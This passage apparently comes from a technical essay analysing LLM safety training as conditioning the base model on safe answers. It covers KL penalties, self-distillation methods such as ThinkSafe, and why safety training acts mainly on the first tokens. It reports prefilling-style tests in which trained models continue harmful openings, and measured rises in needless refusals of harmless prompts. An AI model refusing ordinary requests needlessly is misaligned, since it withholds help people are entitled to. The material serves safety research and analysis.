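During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is h × s. A well-explained refusal that offers alternatives also gets credit for helpfulness. The judge receives only the prompt and the final answer, so the event does not directly cover the model's reasoning.

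This reward conditions the model on something closer to "safe and helpful" than to safety alone, because a perfectly safe but useless answer gets zero reward, just like a severely unsafe one. A borderline answer with safety s = 0.8 and helpfulness h = 1 also gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe one with h = 0.5. How often this happens depends on how strictly the judge scores borderline answers.

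Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained with safe completion to one that differed only in using refusal training, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, its answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also rated answers to a smaller set of prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These ratings are useful because the reviewers did not share the training judge's definition of safety.

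Other developers keep refusal as the target but try to improve the refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, preserves which requests a model refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This amounts to conditioning on a subset of refusals.

The graded safety score also affects which unsafe answers remain. A yes/no verdict should leave the ratio of severe to mild harms unchanged, whereas a score that falls with severity should remove severe harms faster. Yuan and colleagues found a shift toward milder harms. On prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, but unsafe answers also became milder in the controlled comparison.

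## How far actual safety training meets the assumptions

Claim 2 was that a trained model comes close to the conditioned model. The mathematics supports this only if training includes a KL penalty measured from the base model, follows the penalty's gradient correctly, and adjusts a network flexible enough to represent the result. In 2025 and 2026, developers often did not meet all of these conditions. Missing one doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, but it removes a reason to expect the model's safe answers to keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model.

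### Training without a penalty

When Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to language models in 2019, they chose a target divergence and let a controller raise β whenever the model exceeded it. Practitioners later moved to a small fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning models have no penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 models trained without one. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and others found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

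These recipes still restrain training, but they do so by limiting the gap between the model being trained and the slightly different copy that generated the answers. This prevents unstable steps but doesn't stop the model from slowly drifting away from the original. Most of the recipes reward success that a program can check, which is harder to over-optimise than a learned reward, so they are weak evidence of what the same developers do in safety training.

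Some researchers drop the penalty to make models safer. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that the penalty conflicts with safety training because it pulls the model back towards an unsafe reference model. They worked with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and scores each relative to the others. Without the penalty, GRPO made the models safe but considerably worse at general tasks. Adding it preserved their general abilities but lost much of the gain in safety.

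Their alternative restricts the weights instead of the output probabilities. They run 1,000 general examples through the model and record the inputs K to each weight matrix W. They then allow only changes Δ for which ΔK ≈ 0, so that (W + Δ)K ≈ WK and the matrix gives nearly the same outputs for those examples. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while its score on the MATH benchmark stayed at about 75%. This is a good practical result, but the method does not favour the conditioned model over other safe models on harmful prompts. The model's internal activity on such prompts moved further than under either version of GRPO.

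### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may stay near its starting point even without a penalty for moving away from it (β = 0). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with a yes/no reward and no such penalty. The model's scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed as it learned the new tasks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but degraded the model's old skills much more.

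A model's divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. The two that trained on the model's own current answers made it diverge least, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers.

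They explain this as a series of projections. By the projection identity, keeping only the correct answers from a model's own samples gives the fully correct distribution closest to that model. If training repeatedly fits the network to such a distribution, it converges to the closest fully correct model that the network can represent. The proof assumes further regularity conditions and that the representable distributions form a convex set, which is not generally true of neural networks.

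Ordinary gradient steps don't necessarily act like complete projections. Suppose a model of the earlier five-answer example has one adjustable score per answer, with probabilities proportional to exp(score). Gradient ascent on the average reward raises each safe answer's score at a rate proportional to its current probability, so common safe answers become even more common relative to rare ones. By the time the model is 99% safe, the second answer makes up 79% of its safe answers, compared with 44% in the conditioned model. The model's divergence from the base model is then 0.91 nats, although 0.64 nats would have been enough to reach 99% safety.

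The image experiment also suggests that penalty-free training ends up near the closest solution but not at it. The network was shown a handwritten digit, and any answer that matched it in being odd or even counted as correct. This task is simple enough that the closest fully correct distribution can be calculated exactly. Supervised training on that distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. None of these experiments involved safety training, where the rewarded answers may be much rarer at the start.

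### The reference model

When training includes a penalty, it usually measures distance from a model that has already been fine-tuned. Niu and colleagues started from "Instruct" versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Papers often call such a starting model the "base model", which makes it easy to confuse with a model that has only been pretrained.

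Suppose 20% of the original base model's safe answers to a prompt are refusals, and earlier fine-tuning has raised this share to 90%. Conditioning the fine-tuned model on safety leaves the share at 90%. The result exactly matches the fine-tuned reference model conditioned on safety, but the odds of a refusal rather than another safe answer are 36 times higher than in the base model. The penalty misses this change because it measures divergence only from the fine-tuned model. A small divergence from an Instruct model is therefore weak evidence of closeness to the base model.

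Some developers also replace the reference with the current model at intervals during training, so the tilts accumulate. If every round reached its optimum with the same reward and β, n rounds would multiply λ by n. In that case, the final model could move much further from the original than one would expect from the stated β.

### Estimating the penalty

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require adding up a term for every possible answer, so training programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two common estimators. Let ρ be the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the trained model's. The K1 estimator adds up −log ρ over the tokens of an answer, and K3 adds up ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both equal the KL divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less.

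However, training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an estimator that gives the correct value can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the network's parameters changes both the estimate for a given answer and which answers the network is likely to produce. Putting the estimator in the reward captures only the effect on which answers appear, while putting it in the loss, which the program differentiates directly, captures only the effect on the estimate.

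| Estimator and placement | Average effect | Outcome when training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The correct reverse-KL gradient | Stable, with the best scores of the four |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty, only added noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | A biased gradient | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | The gradient of a forward KL for each token | Stable, with lower scores than K1 in the reward |

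GRPO commonly uses the K3 estimator of KL divergence in the loss, so a paper may state a reverse-KL objective that its code does not actually optimize. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science, in relative terms, with the K1 estimator in the reward than with K3 in the loss. They did not test safety.

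The consequences for safety are easiest to see with one-token answers. Using K3 in the loss then amounts to maximising the average reward minus β · KL(ref||π), where ref is the reference model. The optimum is

π(y) = β · ref(y)/(c − r(y)),

with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a yes/no reward, all safe answers still gain by the same factor, but training removes fewer unsafe ones. If the reference is safe 86% of the time and β is 0.1, 1.3% of answers remain unsafe. The intended reverse-KL penalty would leave fewer than one in 100,000. With longer answers, the proportions among safe answers generally change too, because the gain for each opening token depends on how often its continuations turn out safe.

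This may partly explain why Niu and colleagues lost so much safety with the penalty on. They list β = 0.1, and at that value the exact optimum for a 0/1 reward would multiply the odds of a safe answer by about 22,000. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group of answers, which weakens the effect, so the estimator is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What supervised fine-tuning approximates

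Supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty, but training on a model's own filtered answers minimises the forward KL to the conditioned model, as described earlier. If people or another model wrote the answers, training moves the model towards those writers' habits as well as safety. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised training on answers from a reinforcement-trained model gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as the reinforcement learning, which suggests that the target matters more than the algorithm.

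Lee and colleagues tested how the source of the answers affects training by taking two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and training each on the other's answers. Training on Qwen's answers improved the DeepSeek model's safety score by 14.3 percentage points. Training on the DeepSeek model's answers lowered Qwen's reasoning score by 22.6 points. Reasoning got worse in both models, so using a teacher of about the same size doesn't prevent the loss.

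A model's own safe answers are scarcest on the prompts that most need them, which limits the obvious remedy of training only on those answers. In one version, Lee and colleagues drew five answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt with A = 0.9 passes this test 59% of the time, and one with A = 0.1 passes once in 100,000 times. The model was therefore trained mostly to do what it already did. For Qwen3-8B, the combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals rose slightly, from 19.6% before training to 21.3% after.

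The all-five rule makes this a harsh test of pure conditioning. Drawing answers until one is safe would keep every prompt and take 1/A draws on average. For reasoning models, whose answers can run to thousands of tokens, the computation this requires soon becomes a serious obstacle.

### ThinkSafe

In ThinkSafe, the method Lee and colleagues propose, a frozen copy of the student generates the training answers. It answers harmless prompts normally, but for harmful prompts it is first given the refusal instruction described earlier. A separate safety classifier filters out any answers it classifies as unsafe, and the student trains on the rest without seeing the instruction. The reference model in their analysis is the student before this training, so the conditioning starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned.

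The instruction makes safe answers common. For Qwen3-8B, the classifier rejected only 0.16% of the answers to harmful prompts. The target is the conditioned student on harmless prompts, but on harmful prompts it is the steered student conditioned on safety, which may refuse much more often.

Lee and colleagues measure this distortion with w(y), the ratio of an answer's steered probability to its unsteered probability. V is the variance of w over the unsteered student's safe answers, divided by the square of w's mean over the same answers. Steering adds at most log(1 + V) to the divergence. Suppose 20% of a student's safe answers are refusals, and the instruction makes refusals ten times as likely without changing the probabilities of other safe answers. Then V is 1.65, and refusals become 71% of safe answers. Steering adds 0.62 nats of divergence, below the limit of 0.98 nats.

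The table compares ThinkSafe with STAR-1, which trains on 1,000 selected answers from a larger teacher. The safety score averages the harmful-answer rates on three tests and the refusal rate on a fourth test with harmless prompts, so lower is better. The reasoning score is average accuracy on four benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Safety: initial | ThinkSafe | STAR-1 | Reasoning: initial | ThinkSafe | STAR-1 |
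|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 29.7 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 | 17.4 | 25.6 | 64.9 | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 4.5 | 15.4 | 76.1 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 53.8 | 57.3 | 52.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 | 29.5 | 38.0 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 68.2 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 64.5 |

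ThinkSafe improved safety in every case and never lowered the reasoning score by more than about one point. STAR-1 made the largest DeepSeek model safer than ThinkSafe did, but lowered its reasoning score by three points. ThinkSafe's training answers were also much closer than STAR-1's to what the student would have written. On Qwen3-1.7B, their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, was 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1's.

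Lee and colleagues also compared ThinkSafe with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B. GRPO scored 37.0 for safety and 45.7 for reasoning, and took 21.3 hours. ThinkSafe took about three hours, including data generation. Adding a forward-KL term on harmless prompts improved its scores to 26.4 for safety and 45.5 for reasoning.

These results fit the idea that a nearby target preserves abilities. They support claim 2 less directly, because the scores don't measure how close each trained student came to its target. Also, on harmful prompts, that target isn't the conditioned model. The method also depends on what the student learned from earlier safety training. Lee and colleagues caution that a base model without such training may lack the knowledge that the instruction draws out.

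### How well the network fits its target

A language model can't match the conditioned model exactly, since it gives every answer some probability, and limits on what it can represent may also make its answers less varied. One measure of the error is δ = KL(target||trained model). Lee and colleagues prove that the classifier rejects at most a share 1 − exp(−δ) of the trained model's answers. On harmless prompts, the earlier limit of 1 − A on the change in accuracy rises to 1 − A + √(δ/2). With δ = 0.05, the limit on rejected answers is about 5%, but accuracy could change by up to 16 percentage points even if A were 1. Neither bound shows that training makes δ small.

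The results of safety training seem to depend heavily on how much of the network it can change. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated ThinkSafe with all the weights free to change. Qwen3-0.6B then gave harmful answers on HarmBench 8% of the time, compared with 40% in the original experiment. The two groups tested the models differently, but their different starting rates can't explain the gap, because Fu, Yu and colleagues measured the higher rate before safety training (83%, compared with 68%).

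Even when training could change all the weights, the student still differed substantially from the steered copy it was meant to imitate. Fu and colleagues attribute this to training on a fixed set of answers. In their method, the student writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of a copy given a safety instruction. Averaged over five models, this method scored 4.0 points higher on safety and 3.0 points higher on reasoning than their version of ThinkSafe. However, the method's target is an instructed model without any filter, so these better results don't necessarily mean that it comes closer to conditioning.

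### Testing for a constant ratio

Claim 2 has a direct test that doesn't depend on the training method. In a conditioned model, every safe answer to a given prompt has gained by the same factor, so

log π(y|x) − log a(y|x) = −log A for every safe y.

If the trained model is safe only with probability μ, the constant is log(μ/A). To test whether training acts like conditioning, one can draw answers from the base model, keep the safe ones, and compute the log of each one's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the base model. These log ratios should all be equal. Samples from the trained model would tend to miss the safe answers that training had suppressed. In the five-answer model trained by gradient ascent, the ratios for the three safe answers, before taking logs, would be 0.38, 3.57 and 0.93, although the model is 99% safe. Conditioning to the same safety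 rate would make all three 1.98.

The calculation takes little compute when both models' probabilities are available. For an answer that the trained model generates, the K1 estimate is the log of this ratio, with the reference model in place of the base model. Programs normally average the estimate over answers, which hides how much it varies between them. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, reports an average divergence for each token position, which is high on safety prompts and low on general ones. These averages show where a model changed, but a large one could come from a uniform gain for all safe answers or from a shift among them. The quantity V in ThinkSafe's analysis would be a suitable measure if the trained model replaced the steered one.

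None of these safety-training studies reports the ratio test. The test is demanding for long answers, because small differences at each token add up, but it can also be applied to groups of answers, such as refusals and helpful replies. Fu and colleagues measured refusal rates on a set of harmless prompts, which give a rough indication of the result. Their version of ThinkSafe raised the rate from 0.2% to 24% on Qwen3-0.6B, and to between 8% and 27% on the four other models. Conditioning on safety would have left these rates almost unchanged. However, the figures come from always choosing the most probable token, which can turn a small change in probability into a different answer. Measuring the ratio itself would require repeated sampling on the same prompts.

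## Why safety training changes mainly the first words of an answer

The constant-ratio test applies to complete answers, but training can produce that constant ratio only by changing next-token probabilities. The base model determines how much each probability has to change.

### Conditioning one token at a time

Suppose the base model has written part of an answer, and let h be the probability that the answer will turn out safe if the base model finishes it. Before the first token, h equals A. After the last token, h is 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it isn't. The conditioned model gives the next token v the probability

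a(v | text so far, S) = a(v | text so far) × h(after v) / h(before v).

This is Bayes' rule, with v as the hypothesis and a safe ending as the evidence. The new probabilities add up to 1 because h(before v) is the average of h(after v) over the base model's next tokens. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the formula for models whose output must follow a formal grammar. The formula is the text version of Doob's h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on how it ends.

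Multiplying the factors along a whole answer cancels every intermediate h and leaves h at the end divided by h at the start, which is 1/A for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The formula therefore describes the same conditioned model as before, and it also shows at which tokens the factor 1/A builds up.

Computing h exactly can be very hard. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that it can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even if the condition is only that the text ends at a given length. The proof constructs a model that writes a random true or false value for each variable in the formula and stops at once if the values satisfy it. The probability that it stops there is the fraction of possible assignments that satisfy the formula.

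### After a refusal

Conditioning can't raise any token's probability by more than a factor of 1/h(before), because h(after) is at most 1. The conditioned model's divergence from the base model at that position is therefore at most −log h(before). When h(before) is 0.98, this bound is about 0.02 nats, so the conditioned model continues almost exactly as the base model would.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured something close to h on 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When its answer began with "I apologize", the rate was 14.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it was 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the longer opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

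If we treat the Llama averages as values for a single prompt, h rises from 0.31 to 0.86 to 0.98 within five words. The total change from conditioning is 1.16 nats, and the rest of the answer after the longer opening can add no more than 0.02 of that. For ordinary answers, conditioning therefore predicts that safety training changes the first few tokens and leaves the rest nearly unchanged, so finding this pattern in refusals is not evidence of a defect.

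Opening with a refusal doesn't bring h close to 1 in every model. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, studied a coding model fine-tuned on harmful data. For ten requests, the model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.3 and 0.6. For nine of them, the answer began with a refusal and then turned harmful. Conditioning that model on safety would require changes well beyond the opening.

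### After a bad opening

Now suppose an answer has begun badly and h is only 0.05. The base model gives a probability of 0.04 to a next token that would start a retraction, and h would be 0.95 after it. Conditioning raises the token's probability to 0.04 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.76. The divergence from the base model at this position is 1.9 nats, far more than after a refusal. A KL penalty makes little difference, since the tilted model with β = 0.15 would still give the token a probability of 0.74.

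This calculation assumes that an answer can start badly, retract that start and still count as safe. If the judge marks every answer with that opening as unsafe, h is 0, the formula becomes 0/0, and conditioning doesn't determine what follows the opening.

In practice, trained models often failed to recover from a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues tested the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which almost never gave harmful answers under normal conditions. When an answer had already begun harmfully, the models gave harmful answers more than half the time. A conditioned model would always finish safely if a safe ending was still possible.

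Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the trained and base models at each position of 330 harmful answers. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Conditioning does not predict this decline for harmful answers. As long as a retraction could still make the answer safe, the conditioned model has to stop following the harmful answer somewhere before the end, so it must still diverge from the base model.

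The pattern also appears in Llama 3. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, compared the trained and base models on harmful instructions. The divergence between them fell from about 1.8 nats at the first token to about 0.5 by the twentieth.

### Openings that training rarely visits

The KL divergence between two models' answers is a sum over positions, by what is known as the chain rule:

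KL(π||p) is the sum, over positions t, of KL(π(next token)||p(next token)) averaged over the first t − 1 tokens sampled from π.

When p is the tilted model, penalised training minimises this quantity. An error after a particular opening counts only in proportion to how often the trained model π writes that opening.

Suppose a model writes the bad opening above once in 100,000 answers and then continues as the base model would. Over the rest of such an answer, its divergence from the tilted model with β = 0.15 is about 3.5 nats, but because the opening is so rare, this adds only 0.000035 nats to the total. A training run that samples 50,000 answers to the prompt has a 61% chance of never containing the opening. The model can therefore be very close to its target on average and still behave quite differently from it after a bad opening.

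The target does not necessarily make bad openings rare. Suppose the base model opens badly 90% of the time, with h = 0.05 afterwards, and opens with a refusal 10% of the time, with h = 0.98. Then A is 0.143, and the conditioned model still opens badly in 31% of its answers before retracting. That share would fall to about 1% if h after the bad opening were 0.001. Llama-2-7B-Chat, by contrast, began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

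Qi and colleagues give two reasons why safety training favours opening with a refusal. First, people who write demonstrations don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Second, in reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful opening for the judge to penalise.

Training on the base model's own filtered answers would avoid the first problem, because the forward KL weights each opening by how often the conditioned model writes it. In the example, 31% of the training answers would begin badly but end safely, so the network would be trained on many retractions.

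### When the opening settles the harm

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, draws the stronger conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep safety, however well the optimisation works. Young tracks the expected harm of an answer as the model writes it. Let H_t be the expected harm of the answer given its first t tokens, if the model in training completes it. For a yes/no measure of harm, H_t corresponds to 1 − h, except that h is defined for the base model.

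The sequence H_0, H_1, H_2 and so on is a martingale, which means that the average of H_t over possible next tokens equals H_(t−1). Write Δ_t for the change H_t − H_(t−1). Then

harm of the finished answer = average harm + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T,

where T is the length of the answer. Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the variance of harm is the sum of the averages of Δ_t². Young calls the average of Δ_t² the harm information at position t, written I_t. It measures how much the choice of token at that position affects the expected harm.

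The gradient of average harm, which training uses to update the parameters, is also a sum of contributions from each position. The contribution of position t is the average covariance between H_t and the gradient of the chosen token's log probability. This covariance is zero if every possible next token leads to the same expected harm. So if the first k tokens completely determine how harmful an answer is, all later positions contribute nothing. This is Young's zero-gradient theorem, and the smallest such k is the "harm horizon". When later tokens affect expected harm only slightly, their contributions are small, each at most a constant times the square root of I_t.

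In the example with 90% bad openings, the harm information is 0.078 at the opening and 0.030 at the token that may begin a retraction. If training then reduces bad openings to 1% without changing what follows them, the harm information at the retraction token drops to 0.0003. The gradient that could teach the model to retract almost disappears.

The zero-gradient theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the opening has already settled the harm. Under that assumption, h stays the same after every later token, so exact conditioning, like training, would leave the probabilities of those tokens unchanged. Models fall short of conditioning when recovery is still possible but rare in training, because the gradient is then small, though not zero. Young's claim that no standard objective can produce deep safety is therefore too strong when the judge accepts retractions.

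Young also estimates that the final divergence at each position is at most on the order of λ²I_t when λ is small. In the earlier table, a base model that was safe 10% of the time needed a λ of 6.8 to become 99% safe, so the estimate is at best a rough guide to full safety training.

The simplest version of the analysis gives every position its own parameters. In a real network, all positions share the same weights, so a change that promotes refusals at the start also affects later tokens. Young proves that these later effects are uncorrelated with harm beyond the harm horizon. A large divergence late in an answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can recover. Young recommends measuring the probability of recovery as well as the divergence.

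### Autoregressive consistency

Supervised fine-tuning needs a different explanation, because it trains on every token of a refusal whether or not the harm is settled. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) bases its explanation on a property called autoregressive consistency. A base model has this property on a set of answers if, after some position, it gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, for any small ε. The property can hold for harmful answers as well as refusals.

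A model learns little from a token it already predicts. The gradient on the token's own score is 1 minus its probability, so it is 0.9 for a token at 10% and 0.02 for one at 98%. Lyu and colleagues prove that gradients at later positions are at most of order √ε, both for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They also prove that next-token probabilities at later positions stay close to the base model's if the total size of the training steps is small enough, though this condition partly assumes the conclusion.

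Lyu and colleagues tested the property on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B became much more confident about the next token after the first few positions. The researchers reasonably describe confidence values of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, where many wordings are acceptable, but their theorem requires values near 1. With ε = 0.5, its bound on the gradient is too loose to be useful.

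The account is consistent with conditioning in the case of refusals, since the base model can continue a refusal without further training. It also explains why a harmful opening usually leads to a harmful answer. A token that starts a retraction and has a base probability of 0.04 would have a large gradient if it appeared in the training data, but the usual data don't include it, so the account doesn't imply that retractions are hard to learn.

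A measurement by Fu and colleagues suggests that weak gradients are only part of the explanation. They compared Qwen3-0.6B's next-token probabilities with and without a safety instruction, keeping the weights the same, on answers the model had written without the instruction to 500 harmful prompts. The difference peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was largest at openers such as "Here" and "Sure" and at formatting such as heading marks. No safety training took place between the two conditions, so its gradients can't have caused the pattern. The model's tendency to continue the text already written could have caused it, although earlier training may have shaped how the model responds to instructions.

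Bach and colleagues also attribute the pattern to gradients that weaken along the answer, and they call the result incomplete learning. Their evidence is a list of tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the trained model. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words. Calling the learning incomplete on this evidence assumes that safety training should change the probabilities of such tokens. Conditioning would change those probabilities only if the tokens affected the chance of a safe ending.

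### Training models to recover

If models fail to recover from bad openings because training rarely includes them, one remedy is to add them to the training data. Qi and colleagues did this with 256 examples, each combining a harmful instruction, the start of a harmful answer and a refusal. The model learned to refuse from the beginning in half of the training cases, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the other half. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

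After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat followed a bad opening with harmful text in 3% to 5% of cases, depending on the opening's length, compared with 42% to 57% before. It also diverged more from the base model at later positions in harmful answers. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, its win rate against an older model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Young's analysis formalizes this remedy by adding a penalty for failing to produce a "recovery token", such as the start of an apology, after each of a chosen set of harmful openings. The penalty has weight μγ^(t−1) at position t, where γ is at most 1. Beyond the harm horizon, the optimum raises the log odds of a recovery token by exactly this weight. In the earlier example, raising the log odds by 4.3 would increase the retracting token's probability from 0.04 to 0.76, the same value that conditioning gives.

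The effect can fade quickly with depth. With μ = 4.3 and γ = 0.95, the same token would reach only 0.056 at position 50. Setting γ to 1 avoids this, but then the total divergence from the base model keeps growing with the length of the answer. A retraction that the base model makes one time in a million would need an increase of about 15. The penalty also rewards words that usually begin a refusal, whether or not the answer is safe. Young notes that stopping midway can be worse than finishing with proper context.

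Choosing which openings to include is harder. Lyu and colleagues tested the kind of recovery training that Qi and colleagues proposed. When the harmful passage came at the beginning, the model continued it harmfully in 4% to 21% of cases, with higher rates for longer passages. When the passage came later, in an answer that had begun as a refusal, it did so in 18% to 34% of cases. A refusal opening makes a safe ending likely on average, but a harmful passage can lower h again at any point.

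Lyu and colleagues therefore trained the model on harmful passages at many positions, each time choosing the one from which it was least likely to recover. This reduced the rate of harmful continuations for later passages to 3–6%. Results for passages at the beginning were about the same as, or slightly worse than, those with ordinary recovery training.

In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that any fixed collection of bad openings covers too few of the mistakes a reasoning model makes, and that these mistakes change during training. In their method, a second model checks the reasoning as it appears. When the reasoning becomes unsafe, the program stores the text up to the first unsafe token. Later training starts from that text and gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is safe. New texts replace the oldest ones.

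In terms of the chain rule, this gives extra weight to bad states that the current model reaches, however rarely, but still gives no weight to states it never reaches on the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues used 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts on three reasoning models, and report better recovery, including on kinds of adversarial prompt that did not appear in training.

Bach and colleagues instead penalise the tokens that the base model favours on harmful answers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this reduced harmful continuations of a bad opening from 23% to 0.5%, compared with 0.8% for the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. They had first tried suppressing the same tokens without training, while a Llama 3.1 model generated its answers. The model's divergence from the base model then stayed between about 6 and 10 nats at each of the first 20 or so positions. Conditioning on safety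 would require 10 nats at a single position only if the base model had less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of ending safely from there. A method can therefore make a model recover reliably while moving it much further from the base model than safety alone requires.

### Where newer methods change the answer

Some recent training changes later tokens substantially. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer becomes. From position 20 to position 100, the average fall in log probability was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with a staged curriculum, which correspond to reductions in probability by factors of about 27 and 8,100. The curriculum-trained models also recovered better from bad openings, which is direct evidence here that the later changes matter for safety.

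In reasoning models, the decision to help or refuse can come well after the first words. The training in *SAVeR²* rewards a model for assessing the safety of a request in its reasoning, as well as for a harmless answer. On safety prompts, the trained model's divergence from the base model stays high deep into the answer. Conditioning the base model on that reward would have a similar effect, because the required event is narrower than S. An answer must also contain a safety assessment, which a harmless opening doesn't guarantee. The persistent divergence may therefore come from the assessments and needn't mean the model recovers better from a bad start.

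*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a conversation before committing to a decision. Its versions with and without safety training diverge throughout the assessment, most strongly near the token that states the decision, and the divergence then gradually disappears. This is the early-token pattern at a later position. The rest of the answer mostly follows from the stated decision, as the rest of an ordinary refusal follows from "I cannot".

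## Unsafe capabilities that remain after conditioning

On a given prompt, conditioning sets the probability of unsafe answers to zero, but it does not constrain what the model knows or could do in other circumstances. A model may therefore be safe on every prompt anyone has tried and still have all the dangerous abilities of the base model.

### Probability and capability

Suppose a developer offers the conditioned model as a service by rejection sampling. Users never see an unsafe answer, but the base model behind the filter is unchanged. It therefore keeps its capability, meaning what it can do with a suitable prompt, extra information or a little more training. A different network that had never learned the dangerous material could give users almost the same answers, so output probabilities on a set of prompts don't show which network produced them.

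Tilting the base model by a yes/no safety reward makes unsafe answers rarer but leaves their proportions relative to each other unchanged. If 30% of the base model's harmful answers to a chemistry question are accurate enough to be dangerous, then 30% of the tilted model's harmful answers are too, however rarely it gives one.

Some unsafe capabilities have to remain after conditioning. A model that refuses to write a phishing email must have some knowledge of phishing. Other harms need no special knowledge, since any model that writes fluent English can write an insult.

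### How much risk a tilt leaves

The tilted model's rate of unsafe answers is 1 − μ, where μ is given by the earlier formula. The table shows this rate for three values of λ. The last column gives the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 1,000 independent draws when A is 0.1.

| λ | Unsafe answers, A = 0.1 | Unsafe answers, A = 0.001 | Unsafe answers, A = 0.000001 | At least one in 1,000 draws, A = 0.1 |
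|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 10% | 93% | 99.99% | almost 100% |
| 9.1 | 0.1% | 10% | 99% | 63% |
| 13.7 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 53% | 1% |

At λ = 9.1, the rate of unsafe responses is 0.1% on one prompt and 10% on another where the base model was safe less often. Even 0.1% is high for a system that answers many requests, since it gives a 63% chance of at least one unsafe response in 1,000 draws.

In the ideal case, more training reduces this risk quickly. Raising λ from 13.7 to 20.6 is enough to keep the chance of any failure at 1% over a million draws instead of a thousand. A real network may not follow the formula to such low rates, because errors in fitting the target can easily exceed one in a million.

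The 63% figure also assumes that every draw carries the same risk. An average failure rate of 0.1% could instead mean that the model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never fails on the rest. Someone who drew 1,000 answers to a randomly chosen prompt would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing an unsafe one, while someone who knew the bad prompt would see one on the first draw. Developers who report only an average rate don't show which of these cases applies.

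### Whether positive probability matters

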